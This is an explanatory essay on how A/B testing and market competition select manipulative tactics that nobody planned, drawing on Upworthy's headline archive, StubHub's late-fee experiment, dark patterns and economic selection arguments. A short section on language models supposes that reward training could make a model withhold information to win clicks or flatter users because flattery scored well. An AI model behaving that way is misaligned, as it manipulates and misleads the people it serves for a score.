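# Manipulative tactics that markets and A/B tests select without anyone planning them

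## How testing can produce a tactic that nobody planned

A headline, a sales script or a web page can manipulate people even though nobody set out to manipulate them. Typically someone tried several versions and kept the one that worked best, and other people then copied it. None of them had to know why it worked. Natural selection similarly produces organs that look designed but had no designer. Biologists and philosophers have spent decades working out how to talk about such cases, and their vocabulary applies fairly directly to headlines. It may also apply to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which pick up much of their behaviour from scores during training rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote.

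A tactic is any repeatable way of influencing people, such as a headline format, a sales line or a page design. It is unplanned if nobody intended its manipulative effect when it was first used, regardless of who wrote the words.

### Four headlines for one story

Upworthy, an American site that began in 2012 and became famous for its headlines, ran a randomized test on every article it published. The staff wrote four headlines for a story about cannabis. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) lists them with their click-through rates (CTR), the number of clicks on a headline divided by the number of times the site showed it.

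| Headline (shortened) | CTR | Clicks per 3,800 views |
|---|---|---|
| "If The Numbers 4 And 20 Mean Something To You…" | 0.94% | 36 |
| "What He Has To Say About Pot Is Going To Make Both Sides Angry…" | 0.79% | 30 |
| "…Why Do We Only Obsess About This One?" | 0.60% | 23 |
| "He Explains Why The Question 'What Are You Smoking' Is Actually…" | 0.58% | 22 |

The last column is an estimate, because Robertson and colleagues give the four rates without view counts. It shows what each rate would come to at about 3,800 views, the average for a headline in their study.

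An A/B test is an experiment that shows different versions of something to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Random assignment keeps the groups from differing in any systematic way. If one headline ran only in the morning and another only in the evening, a difference in clicks might come from the readers rather than the words. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the website Upworthy ran these tests. Whenever a browser requested a page, the site picked a version at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They then chose a version, usually the one with the highest click rate, and the site showed only that one.

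From the four rates, an editor can tell that the first headline is worth keeping, but not why it succeeded. The full line contains an in-joke (420 is slang for cannabis), a swearword, a direct address to "you" and a promise about something it does not describe, and any of these could have brought in the extra clicks. To separate their effects, someone would have to test the same line with and without the swearword, then with and without the joke, and so on. Matias and colleagues report that Upworthy's writers had no concept of a control group and instead put up the versions they expected to be most influential. Some tests also changed the picture along with the headline, rarely in every combination, so the picture may have brought in the extra clicks in those tests.

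Luck could also explain the differences between the headlines. At 3,800 views each, the first headline beat the second by about six clicks, and two equally good headlines with that many views would differ by at least six clicks about half the time. The gap of about fourteen clicks between first and last is harder to explain by luck. But four headlines make six pairs, and at least one of six comparisons will fairly often show a large gap by chance.

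A technical fault may also have affected the cannabis test. Matias (2024) reported that a cache, which stores web pages to handle bursts of traffic, had probably broken the random assignment in tests from June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014, about 22% of the archive. The cache seems to have sent everyone the same version for a while, then sent everyone the next one. The published table gives no date for the cannabis test, so it could be one of these.

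An editor could ignore all of this and choose a winner from the counts alone. The dashboard's "significance" column had little to do with statistical significance. It showed the result of an in-house formula that compared a version with earlier ones on the same pages, and the engineers kept changing the formula. Editors kept winners anyway, so a headline can come into use because of an effect that nobody has identified.

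### Variation, success and copying

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents. None of the principles refers to genes, and Lewontin thought the same logic could predict change at every level of biological organization.

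Selection can also act on things that are not organisms. Lewens recounts in *Cultural Selection* that Darwin held that words compete, and that he called the survival of the favoured ones natural selection. The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution?* gives the example of the past tense of "to chide". Some people say "chid" and others "chided", and each speaker picks up a form by hearing it. If one form becomes more common as the other becomes rarer, the language has evolved.

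Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site tested the most promising ones and kept the winner, judged by clicks. A headline about the numbers 4 and 20 can't be reused for a story about school lunches, but writers can reuse a headline's form, such as a wink at insiders or an unnamed subject. A writer who sees such a form win is likely to try it again, and so is a writer at another site. Many publishers did adopt headline styles like Upworthy's. Where they did so because the styles worked, this was cultural selection, in which some variants spread more than others because their effects lead people to keep or copy them.

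The analogy with biological evolution is imperfect because mutations arise without regard to what would help, whereas headline writers write what they guess will work. This is called guided variation, and it makes the process much less blind than evolution. Whether the process still counts as selection depends partly on the definition. Lewens sees no need to pick one correct definition of cultural selection, since different theorists use the concept for different purposes.

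One variant can spread more than another without the difference between them being the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses causation to distinguish selection from drift, the biologists' term for change by chance. A headline that won by six lucky clicks came into use through drift. One test of four headlines cannot show selection for a feature, because that requires evidence that the feature keeps winning over many tests. Robertson and colleagues, for instance, found across thousands of tests that negative words raised the click-through rate.

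### Which influences are manipulative

A headline can win an A/B test by describing a good story well, so winning doesn't by itself make a headline manipulative.

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. His reasons have failed to convince her, and he is unwilling to use force. He can still exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty about hers, nag her, or play on one of her fears until she changes her mind. Most people would call at least some of these tactics manipulation.

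It is harder to say what these methods have in common. Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Others define it as trickery that leads the target to believe something false, feel an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or focus on the wrong thing. A third group defines it as pressure too weak to count as coercion. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. For example, the trickery account leaves out nagging, which deceives nobody. The first account includes dressing up for a job interview, which influences the interviewer by something other than reasons, though hardly anyone would call it manipulation. For headlines and sales scripts, it is enough to define manipulation roughly as getting people to act through trickery or pressure instead of reasons, without using force.

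The cannabis headlines are mild cases at most by that standard, and people who wrote about Upworthy at the time disagreed about the style in general. Laboratorium's *The Simple Distinction That Will Completely Change How You Think About Upworthy* (2013) objects to headlines that hide what a post says, because they withhold what readers need to decide whether to read it. It distinguishes these from interesting headlines, which tell readers why they should care about the post. Dash (2014), in *One simple trick worked to improve headlines*, was less critical and thought an evocative headline was good if it brought people to content of substance, but conceded that the style can be manipulative in the wrong hands.

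All four cannabis headlines withhold what the story says, so all four fall on the wrong side of Laboratorium's line. But the headlines that concealed more did not consistently do better. The second headline names pot and did better than the third, which gives no clue to its subject. The winner tells anyone who knows the slang what the story is about. This test alone is weak evidence that readers rewarded concealment.

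Automation makes the worry more serious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and page layouts and keeps whatever increases a target such as purchases or time on the platform. It could plausibly end up with features that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately. No editor needs to look at the variants. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires an intention, and so about whether the word strictly applies here, but users who buy something under the influence of such a page have spent the money whether or not it does.

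### What a selected thing is for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only pumping is their function. One common explanation is that hearts exist now because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive, while the sound was a by-product. On this view, a thing's etiological function consists of the past effects that explain why things of its kind exist or persist. The philosopher Larry Wright gave an early version, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out in two parts: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. This excludes lucky uses, such as noses holding up glasses, because they don't explain why people have noses. It also allows for failure, since a damaged heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function. The definition doesn't mention anyone's intentions,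 which makes it useful for thinking about unplanned tactics. According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Ruth Millikan, one of the philosophers who developed the idea, allows that functions can come from selection among memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from each other.

### Models that learn from a score

A language model has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which together determine what text it produces. The standard way to set them is gradient descent. A training program measures the error in the model's output, calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that error, and then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces it. The program repeats this many times on new examples. Reinforcement learning suits tasks that have no single correct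 answer. The model produces an output, a person or another program scores it, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, usually through similar small parameter changes. Suppose a model writes headlines and is scored on click-through rate. If withholding the subject of a story drew clicks, training would tend to make withholding more common, without anyone having to tell the model to do it.

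### Three open questions

Some of these tactics may have been planned. Somebody wrote each Upworthy headline to get clicks, and a skilled writer may have known which weakness a line exploited. In that case, the test only confirmed the writer's plan. The archive is little help in identifying such cases, because it records headlines, views and clicks but not what the writers intended.

If some tactics are unplanned, there is still the question of whether selection gives them a manipulative function. Editors kept headlines that got clicks. Where a headline got them by leaving its subject unnamed, one could argue that the function of this form is to withhold information from readers, or that it is only to get clicks, by whatever means. This question doesn't arise for a tactic that spread without selection, as can happen through cultural attraction. People who pass on an idea tend to change it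 towards certain forms, so a form can become common even though nobody picked it for its results.

It is unclear whether a trained model's behaviour is a case of the same kind. A model that flatters its users because flattery scored well resembles a headline that editors kept because it drew clicks, and possibly nobody planned either one. But Upworthy's editors chose among rival versions and dropped the losers, while gradient descent alters a single model step by step. It is not obvious that the altered model has ancestors in the way a heart does, and without ancestors or some substitute for them, the etiological definition may not apply to its flattery.

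## What it means to say that no designer planned a tactic

Suppose a travel site sells insurance through a pre-ticked checkbox on its payment page. Some customers want the insurance, but others never notice the box and pay for cover they didn't want. The company could have ended up with this design in several ways, which differ in what people there knew.

Software may have ticked the box. A program that assembles pages from interchangeable parts could try the box ticked and unticked, in various sizes and positions, and keep the combination that earns the most. In that case nobody composed the page, and perhaps nobody at the company has ever looked at it. Or a designer may have ticked the box to save customers a click, without realizing how many would overlook it. The company may also have run a test, seen insurance sales jump, worked out from the refund requests that many buyers had missed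 the box, and kept it anyway. Or someone may have ticked the box because customers would overlook it.

These four cases can be called uncomposed, unforeseen, discovered and planned. Only an uncomposed or unforeseen tactic is unplanned when it comes into use. A discovered tactic starts out as one of those two, but then somebody understands what it does and keeps it, so the company can no longer say that it didn't know.

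Persuasive material can have effects its writers did not foresee, even though they usually have some idea of what they are doing. *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (Hanson and Kysar 1999) describes research by Neil Weinstein and William Klein on health campaigns that were supposed to make people more realistic about their own risks. Some formats had the opposite effect. People who read a list of worst-case risk factors became more optimistic, because they compared themselves with someone who did everything wrong. A company with a risky product could print the same list and benefit from it without knowing why it helped.

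The line between unforeseen and discovered tactics is blurry, because people can know that a version did better without knowing why, as Upworthy's editors often did. In a large company, a designer may know about the ticked box, an analyst about the extra revenue and the support staff about the refund requests, and perhaps nobody has connected the three. A manager may also suspect the truth and decide not to check. That case is closer to discovered, since the suspicion is the reason for not checking.

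### Experimenters and markets

A tactic can stay in use because an experimenter compared it with other versions and picked it, or because companies with less profitable practices lost money and closed. Both are selection, but only the first requires someone to know how the tactic performed against the alternatives.

An experimenter compares variants over days or weeks, using a metric that somebody chose. Somebody can notice a difference in the results and ask about it, so an unforeseen tactic easily becomes a discovered one. Markets select whole firms by profit, usually over years, and nobody has to make a comparison. Because a firm survives or fails with all of its hundreds of practices together, a useless sales tactic can last for decades in a company that makes its money some other way. A firm's survival is therefore much weaker evidence that a tactic works than a win in a good test.

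Markets and A/B tests can also favor different designs. Google once changed the labels on its search ads, making the ads harder to tell apart from ordinary results. The change presumably brought in more ad clicks, but Google reversed it after a public backlash. A few days of click counts would not have shown the loss of trust.

### The market argument

The economist Armen Alchian worked out a general account of market selection, which doesn't mention manipulation, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms can't use profit maximization, the standard textbook assumption, as a guide when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. He suggested looking at survival instead. Firms that make profits stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands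 of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with gasoline stations on only one road. Someone who knows which road has the stations can predict where the travellers who are still moving will be, even though none of them had a good reason for choosing it.

Alchian then added purposeful behavior to the model. Firms copy what successful firms seem to have in common, often without knowing which practice caused the success. They copy imperfectly, and some of their mistakes are improvements. In his analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

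Alchian cautioned that selection can only work on actions somebody has tried, and that a surviving firm only has to be better than its actual competitors, which may not be very good. Firms can also survive by luck, which he illustrated with an example from the mathematician Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, a firm's sales methods may have done nothing to help it last a century.

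Hanson and Kysar applied this kind of reasoning to consumers' mistakes, roughly as follows:

1. People misjudge the risks and benefits of products in systematic ways.
2. The presentation of a product affects these misjudgements, and therefore what people will pay.
3. A manufacturer whose presentation makes its product seem safer or better than it is can sell more or charge more.
4. Manufacturers that don't do this earn less, and competition eventually drives them out.

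The remaining firms behave as if they had read the psychological literature, "whether by design or not". They might even exploit a bias that psychologists haven't discovered yet.

Hanson and Kysar call this result inevitable, which seems too strong, because on Alchian's account honest firms do fine as long as no competitor has hit on the manipulative presentation. Hanson and Kysar's evidence also doesn't isolate unplanned manipulation. Their companion article surveys marketing research and common practices in gas stations and supermarkets, then concentrates on the cigarette industry's decades of sophisticated marketing, which seems to have involved a great deal of planning.

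The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller made a related argument in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). They use "phishing" to mean getting people to do things that serve the phisherman's interests but not their own. In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof traced the idea to a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about 25 years earlier. Kahneman had said that psychology treats humans as machines prone to error, while the basic idea of economics is equilibrium, in which somebody takes every opportunity for profit. If both are right, somebody will also take the opportunities to profit from human error. Akerlof and Shiller call the result a phishing equilibrium. They don't think it takes many bad people. In Evonomics, they blame competitive pressure and write that most people play by the rules and are just trying to make a good living.

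Alchian's mechanism, like Hanson and Kysar's, can work without anyone understanding what they are doing. Alchian's works mainly through the failure of unprofitable firms, whereas Akerlof describes business people who look for unusual profits, notice a weakness in customers and knowingly invest in exploiting it. A phishing equilibrium explains why a manipulative practice will probably turn up even in a trade full of decent people, but whoever introduces it may well have planned it.

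### When the argument works

All of these arguments depend on competition, because a protected monopoly can give up some profit and stay in business. They also depend on buyers who make exploitable mistakes, though a small number may be enough. Econlib's *Phools and Their Money*, a review of the book, describes the spam emails of the mid-1990s, which annoyed most recipients. The reviewer assumes that enough recipients bought something to make the emails profitable.

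The third condition is that the tactic must earn the firm more than it loses through a damaged reputation. This condition often fails, and many markets have honest sellers. Shared norms within a trade and long relationships with customers probably help keep them honest.

Akerlof uses the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis as an example of reputation failing to protect buyers. The agencies had built their reputations over almost a century, and for most of that time the people who asked for ratings wanted accurate ones. As finance became more competitive, an agency that gave low ratings started to lose business. Investors still trusted the agencies because of their reputations, so they believed inflated ratings until the crash.

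### StubHub hides its fees

StubHub, a website where people resell concert and sports tickets, gave economists the data from one of its pricing experiments. This makes it one of the better documented cases of a company testing a questionable tactic and then adopting it.

Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) describe the experiment in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. The site had shown prices with all fees included since January 2014. Between August 19 and August 31, 2015, it randomly assigned half of its American visitors to see ticket prices without fees until checkout. The other half saw the full price from the start, with prominent notices that it included everything. The fees were 15% of the ticket price, plus any shipping. Several million people took part.

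Visitors who saw the fees late spent 20.6% more. They were 14.1% more likely to buy, and those who bought spent 5.4% more, which together imply an increase of about 20%. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the increase to people choosing more expensive tickets. They treat this as a minimum because the additional buyers probably chose cheaper tickets, which lowers the average.

The click data give a fairly good idea of how this happened. A ticket that costs $115 with fees looks like a $100 ticket without them, and late-fee visitors were 19% more likely to select a ticket. Many left when they saw the total, and only 18.5% of those who reached the last step bought the ticket, compared with 33.4% in the other group. Sales still rose because so many more late-fee visitors reached that step. Fewer than a quarter of the late-fee visitors went back to look for something cheaper. Experience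 helped only a little, since people with at least ten earlier visits still spent 15% more when the fees came late.

On September 1, the day after the experiment ended, StubHub switched the entire site to late fees.

Somebody created the late-fee page, and it is hard to believe that nobody foresaw its effect. StubHub had shown its fees late before 2014, and so had Ticketmaster. In an earlier StubHub test, run in 2012 on 99 Major League Soccer games, people were about 12% less likely to buy when the first price they saw included the fees. That result was weak on its own (p = 0.076, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one such test in thirteen), but StubHub still had a reason to expect what happened in 2015.

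StubHub had at least discovered the tactic by September 2015, and quite possibly planned it. Blake and colleagues report what buyers did but not what StubHub's managers hoped for, so we can only infer whether the tactic was discovered or planned. Kane Sweeney, a co-author of the paper, had been StubHub's head of data science, so at least one insider came to understand the mechanism well.

If profit is proportional to revenue, StubHub's gain of 20.6% per visitor was worthwhile unless damage to its reputation drove away more than about 17% of its visitors (1 − 1/1.206). Blake and colleagues found no such loss. Buyers who had seen late fees during the experiment were 3.3% less likely to stop using the site over the following twelve months. However, everybody saw late fees from September onwards, so this result compares people with slightly more and slightly less exposure, and can't show how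 many customers StubHub would have kept with honest first prices. According to Deceptive Design, a website that collects such cases, the attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued StubHub in August 2024 over hidden fees and manipulative design, including countdown timers.

Hiding a charge doesn't always pay. Blake and colleagues discuss an experiment with over 34,000 customers in which a German cinema chain hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started a purchase, but more also gave up when they saw the total, and the two effects cancelled out. A manager who went by that test would have had no reason to keep hiding the surcharge.

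### Where dark patterns come from

Late fees are a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users into decisions against their own interests. Dark patterns have three main origins, all of which involved a lot of planning.

The oldest of the three is retail, with its "closing down" sales at shops that stay open and its prices just below a round number. The second is research on nudging, which uses defaults and framing to change what people choose. Governments used it for public purposes. For instance, far more people are registered as organ donors in countries that presume consent than in countries that ask for it. Businesses then used the same findings to sell things. The third is growth hacking, a mix of design, programming and marketing that start-ups use to gain users fast. Hotmail did it in 1996 by adding an advertisement for itself to every email its users sent. LinkedIn later settled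 a class action over invitations it had sent to its users' contacts, often without the users' knowledge.

A/B testing made these ideas much easier to turn into working designs. One example is the fake countdown timer, which tells shoppers that an offer is about to expire when it isn't. At least 140 shopping websites have used one. Whoever first programmed such a timer must have known it was false, so the basic idea was planned. The length of the countdown also matters, because too short a time might make shoppers panic and leave, while too long a time wouldn't hurry them. A designer can find the best length, such as fifteen minutes, by testing and without any theory of why it is best, so the length can be unplanned even though the lie is deliberate.

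The person using the tactic may also know less than the person who made it. Some companies sell dark patterns as add-ons that a shop can install with a few lines of code. A shop owner could install a countdown timer this way without checking whether its deadline is real.

Deceptive Design's *The rise of deceptive patterns* gives a practitioner's account of why such designs win tests and spread. A page with a pre-ticked box may persuade a visitor, and a visitor it doesn't persuade may still miss the box. The test counts both as successes. Competitors then see a company making money this way for years without legal consequences, and copy it. The account offers no data on how often this happens, though the more deceptive version did win in the StubHub case.

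### Do companies know what they are doing?

One could object that few of these cases are really unplanned. Growth teams are paid to understand users. They know the research on nudging, can watch where people click, and hear about complaints. If such a team keeps finding designs that confuse customers, ignorance is not a very plausible explanation.

The usual reply is that trying to raise a metric is different from intending the mechanism that raises it. A team with a target for ad clicks might try twenty changes to a page, including a smaller "Sponsored" label. If the smaller label wins, the team has hit its target, and nobody needs to have thought about users mistaking ads for search results. This is believable, especially in companies that run dozens of tests at once.

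The strength of the reply depends on the metric. There are many honest ways to get more clicks, so a click target is weak evidence of what a team intended. A target of fewer completed cancellations is stronger evidence. A company can meet it by improving the service, but a team that controls only the cancellation page can do little except make a last offer or get in the way. The reply also applies better to a tactic's introduction than to its continued use. Once a small label has won a test by a surprising margin, someone will probably wonder why. The Deceptive Design account suggests that some employees do, so for them, at least, the tactic is no longer unforeseen. The account describes how hard it is for them to argue against a profitable design backed by statistics.

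Recent cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, support the objection for some tactics and leave it open for others. Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees* reports a settlement with an online bill payment service and two of its founders. The FTC had accused them of misleading customers about fees and of using advertisements to impersonate the companies that customers owed money to. If the impersonation charge is right, it is hard to see how it could have happened by accident. A company could more easily mislead people about fees without planning to.

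PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) covers a complaint against a network of apps. It describes a $1.99 charge that turns into $45 a month, a personality quiz that ends at a credit card form and a cancel button that leads nowhere. Somebody must have set the two prices, but a dead cancel button could in principle begin as a bug that nobody hurried to fix because revenue looked good. The company would then have discovered the tactic rather than planned it, but customers would see the same page either way.

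To tell these histories apart, an investigator needs the company's own records of what a team wrote before a test, what it saw afterwards and what it did next. Getting company data can be slow. Law360's *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight* reports that, in the FTC's case over Uber's paid subscription service, a federal magistrate judge refused to give the company more time to produce data that had been due on April 10.

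## Headlines selected by clicks

Companies rarely publish their A/B tests, so outsiders usually have to guess what won. Upworthy is an exception, because the company that merged with it in 2017 gave its records to researchers. Matias and colleagues compiled an archive of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 150,817 tested versions and about 8.2 million clicks. With that many tests, researchers can look for features that repeatedly won clicks, including ones the editors may never have noticed.

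### Twenty-five headlines per story

In a 2012 slide deck, Upworthy told its writers to draft 25 headlines for every story and warned that some would be terrible. Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023) quotes the reasoning that people who have run out of obvious ideas get desperate and start to think differently, so a bad 24th headline might be followed by a brilliant 25th.

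On average, a little over four candidates per story were tested, usually in the sidebar of an article. If a writer really produced 25 headlines, the editors rejected about five in six before any reader saw them. But writers may often have stopped earlier. The archive lists 78,232 versions that never ran, about one for every two that did, whereas 25 headlines per story would have left nearly five unused for every one that ran. Perhaps writers instead kept their worst attempts out of the software.

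Editors could also overrule a test. They sometimes published a version other than the best performer, and if they disliked all the results, they could rewrite the headlines and test again. Clicks therefore guided the choice among headlines that people had already filtered.

### The curiosity gap

Upworthy was best known for curiosity-gap headlines, which tell readers enough to make them curious but leave out what would satisfy them. The idea draws on the psychologist George Loewenstein, who in 1994 explained curiosity as the result of noticing a gap in one's knowledge. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes one of the founders' first successes with the technique. A video of Zach Wahls originally had a plain caption with his name and his topic, family. The founders replaced it with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17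 million views.

The word "this" in the new caption is a forward reference, a word or phrase that points to something readers will find only after clicking. "Here's why" and an unidentified "she" do the same. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) contrasts such lines with traditional headlines like the Guardian's "Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt", which gives the news itself. One of the paper's Upworthy examples is about a librarian who refused to lend books to a child because of his skin color. It ends "That Backfired For Her", so readers know the situation but not how it turned out.

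Some evidence suggests that forward references worked. Matias summarizes a study in which Gligorić and colleagues compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and found that words such as "he", "she" and "they" increased clicks. But pronouns are only a rough sign of a curiosity gap, since "I" also increased clicks and "we" reduced them.

Experiments on the curiosity gap had given contradictory results. Of the nine that Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list, three found that curiosity headlines did worse than headlines that summarize the story, two found that they did better and four found no clear difference. Their explanation is that people are most curious when they know a moderate amount. In an earlier experiment with trivia questions, people were most curious about an answer when they were about 50% confident they knew it. A headline might therefore do better with more detail if it is vague and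 with less if it is already detailed.

To check this, they scored Upworthy's headlines for concreteness, using ratings of individual words. "Tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62, and a headline's score is the average of its main words. They then compared headlines within 8,977 tests, keeping the picture constant. In tests where the headlines were vague overall (an average below 2.58), the more concrete headlines got more clicks. Where the headlines were concrete overall (above 3.06), the vaguer ones did better. Between those values, concreteness made no clear difference. The model's predictions for the two extremes give an idea of the size of the effect:

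| Headlines in the test | CTR of the vaguer headline | CTR of the more concrete headline |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguest | 0.86% | 0.91% |
| Most concrete | 1.17% | 1.06% |

Biologists call selection for intermediate values stabilizing selection. An editor who kept cutting information because the last cut had worked would eventually start to lose clicks. But about 51% of Upworthy's tests were in the range where vaguer headlines won, and only 8.7% were in the range where they lost. Upworthy's readers had already chosen to visit a site famous for vague headlines, so other audiences may tolerate less vagueness.

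Concreteness is also an imperfect measure of how much a headline withholds. The caption about the two lesbians and their baby is fairly concrete but hides the point of the video.

### Negative words

Robertson and colleagues started with 22,743 of the archive's randomized tests and removed those with only one headline, such as tests that varied only the picture, which left 12,448. They counted positive and negative words with a standard word list. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

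These are percentages of the click-through rate, so one negative word would raise the average rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. At 3,800 views, that is roughly 54 clicks instead of 53. A headline with this advantage would beat an otherwise equal rival only about 55% of the time, because luck has a much larger effect on any single test. It would take about 400 such contests to distinguish the advantage from chance. No editor could have seen it on a dashboard, but over thousands of tests it would still make the winners slightly more negative than the losers.

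The site randomly assigned whole headlines, and a headline with a negative word may differ in other ways from the headlines it was tested against. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but they couldn't adjust for every difference. The evidence that headlines with negative words drew more clicks is therefore stronger than the evidence that the words themselves caused the extra clicks.

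Upworthy also pointed out, in a reply to the study, that a word list counts "wrong" as negative even in a headline about photographs that prove a stereotype about farmers wrong. Such miscounting would normally make a real effect look smaller. It could create a false one only if readers particularly like seeing someone proved wrong, which is possible.

Headline words associated with sadness increased clicks, those associated with fear or joy reduced them, and those associated with anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear and anger would both increase clicks.

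The caching fault in the archive could have undermined these findings. *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers to treat 7,004 tests as not randomized. Matias reports that Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. The other teams that reran their work found no material change either. But the faulty period includes November 2013, when Upworthy was near its peak, so there is little trustworthy evidence about what worked in its most successful months.

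*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen et al., 2025) analyzed 43,932 headlines from the archive to measure how negative language and words that bring up group identities affect clicks. Headlines with only negative language gained 4.3% in clicks, those with only identity language gained 5.9%, and those with both gained 9.9%, close to the sum of the two. Negativity about a group the reader doesn't belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own group. A publisher that selected headlines purely by clicks would therefore tend to publish more hostility towards outsiders, even if nobody there wanted it.

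This pressure may not exist everywhere. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms, a much wider range of publishers. It reports no average effect of negative language, but large differences between platforms that neither content nor platform structure explained. Upworthy's 2.3% is therefore best read as describing Upworthy's readers in those years.

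### Why the click rate fell

Stories that Upworthy published later drew fewer clicks. In the model by Robertson and colleagues, a story published one standard deviation later in the site's life had about 27% lower odds of a click. A one-standard-deviation increase in negative words raised the odds by only 1.5%. The decline that Robertson and colleagues report is in the click rate, although Nieman Lab's article describes the effect of emotional words as fading over time.

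They suggest that the style worked best when it was new. Upworthy's current staff agree that it lost its novelty around 2014, after publishers of all kinds had copied it. If they are right, the style's success helped to end it by leading others to copy it. Similarly, some biological traits are an advantage only while they are rare.

Habituation is plausible, but the tests can't establish it. Random assignment makes headlines comparable within a test, but not across years. The audience probably changed, since many visitors came through whichever article was popular on Facebook that day. The page layout also changed, and with it the places where people saw the headlines. In *TEA-Time*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) left out the faulty period and grouped similar headlines. A group's click rate typically moved by about 15% from one month to the next. Gradual boredom would not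 easily explain changes that large in both directions.

Parikh and colleagues also tried to predict how the advantage of one group of headlines over another would change during 2014. One of their methods tracked the actual changes closely for one pair of groups, but its predictions for a second pair tended to move in the wrong direction. Editors could not count on the form that won last winter still being the better one.

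A better test of habituation would follow individual readers and compare their responses to the first and the fiftieth such headline. Upworthy's archive has no data on individuals, so it can't be used for this test.

### Forty million headlines

If Upworthy's style spread because it worked, headlines elsewhere should have become more like it. Nickl and colleagues examined about 40 million English-language headlines. Around 9 million came from the New York Times, the Guardian, the Times of India and ABC News Australia, starting in the early 2000s. The other 30 million came from news sites in 20 countries, starting in 2010.

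Headlines grew by roughly a quarter of a word per year. More contained a verb, a pronoun or a word such as "why" or "what". Negative headlines became more common and positive ones rarer. Noun-phrase headlines, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", also became rarer, having made up about half of New York Times headlines in 2000. Full-sentence headlines became more common in the four large outlets, but in the broader collection they increased until 2018 and then declined, possibly because the mix of sites changed.

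The trends were similar in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, although full sentences and negativity increased most on the right. Outlets with high and middling ratings for journalistic quality also changed similarly, but the comparison left out the worst-rated ones. Within the New York Times, the pattern held across sections, so a shift in the kind of news covered is unlikely to explain it.

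Nickl and colleagues interpret this as cultural evolution. Some writers may learn from A/B tests which features work, while others may imitate the headlines they see most, which tend to be the ones that did well. They write that cultural selection "requires no insight into its mechanisms" from the people involved. A feature could spread through imitation even if neither writers nor readers knew that it attracted clicks.

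They acknowledge that their data give only limited support for this, because they measured how common each feature was and had no information on which headlines succeeded. Changes over the years could also have many other causes. Features can spread through random copying, and websites removed the space limits that had kept printed headlines short. Writers' own tastes may matter too. In one earlier study, journalists who rewrote headlines for the web made them longer, although this didn't affect the click rate. If writers share such a preference, it could produce the trend through cultural attraction, without selection.

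Even so, selection probably played some part, because length, negativity and some pronouns had all increased clicks in Upworthy's randomized tests. Random copying is unlikely to have favored those same features in so many outlets. To measure how much selection contributed, researchers would need to know whether writers were more likely to copy successful headlines than unsuccessful ones.

### Facebook changes its ranking

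Upworthy depended on Facebook for much of its audience. In December 2013 Facebook announced that its news feed would favor "high-quality" articles. Upworthy told NPR that its monthly visitors fell from a high of 87 million to 68 million in December and 49 million in January (KPBS, 2017). By November 2014 it had about 20 million.

People disagreed at the time about why Upworthy's traffic fell. An analyst at the measurement company comScore told Digiday that seasonal changes wouldn't explain drops of 30%. Upworthy replied that it saw no sign of a change in visits from Facebook and that the peak had been a temporary spike. HuffPost objected that other viral sites had grown while Upworthy shrank. But a ranking change can move readers from one site to another, and Poynter (2014) named the magazine Mental Floss as an apparent winner. Facebook's change seems the most likely main cause, though the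 size of its effect is uncertain.

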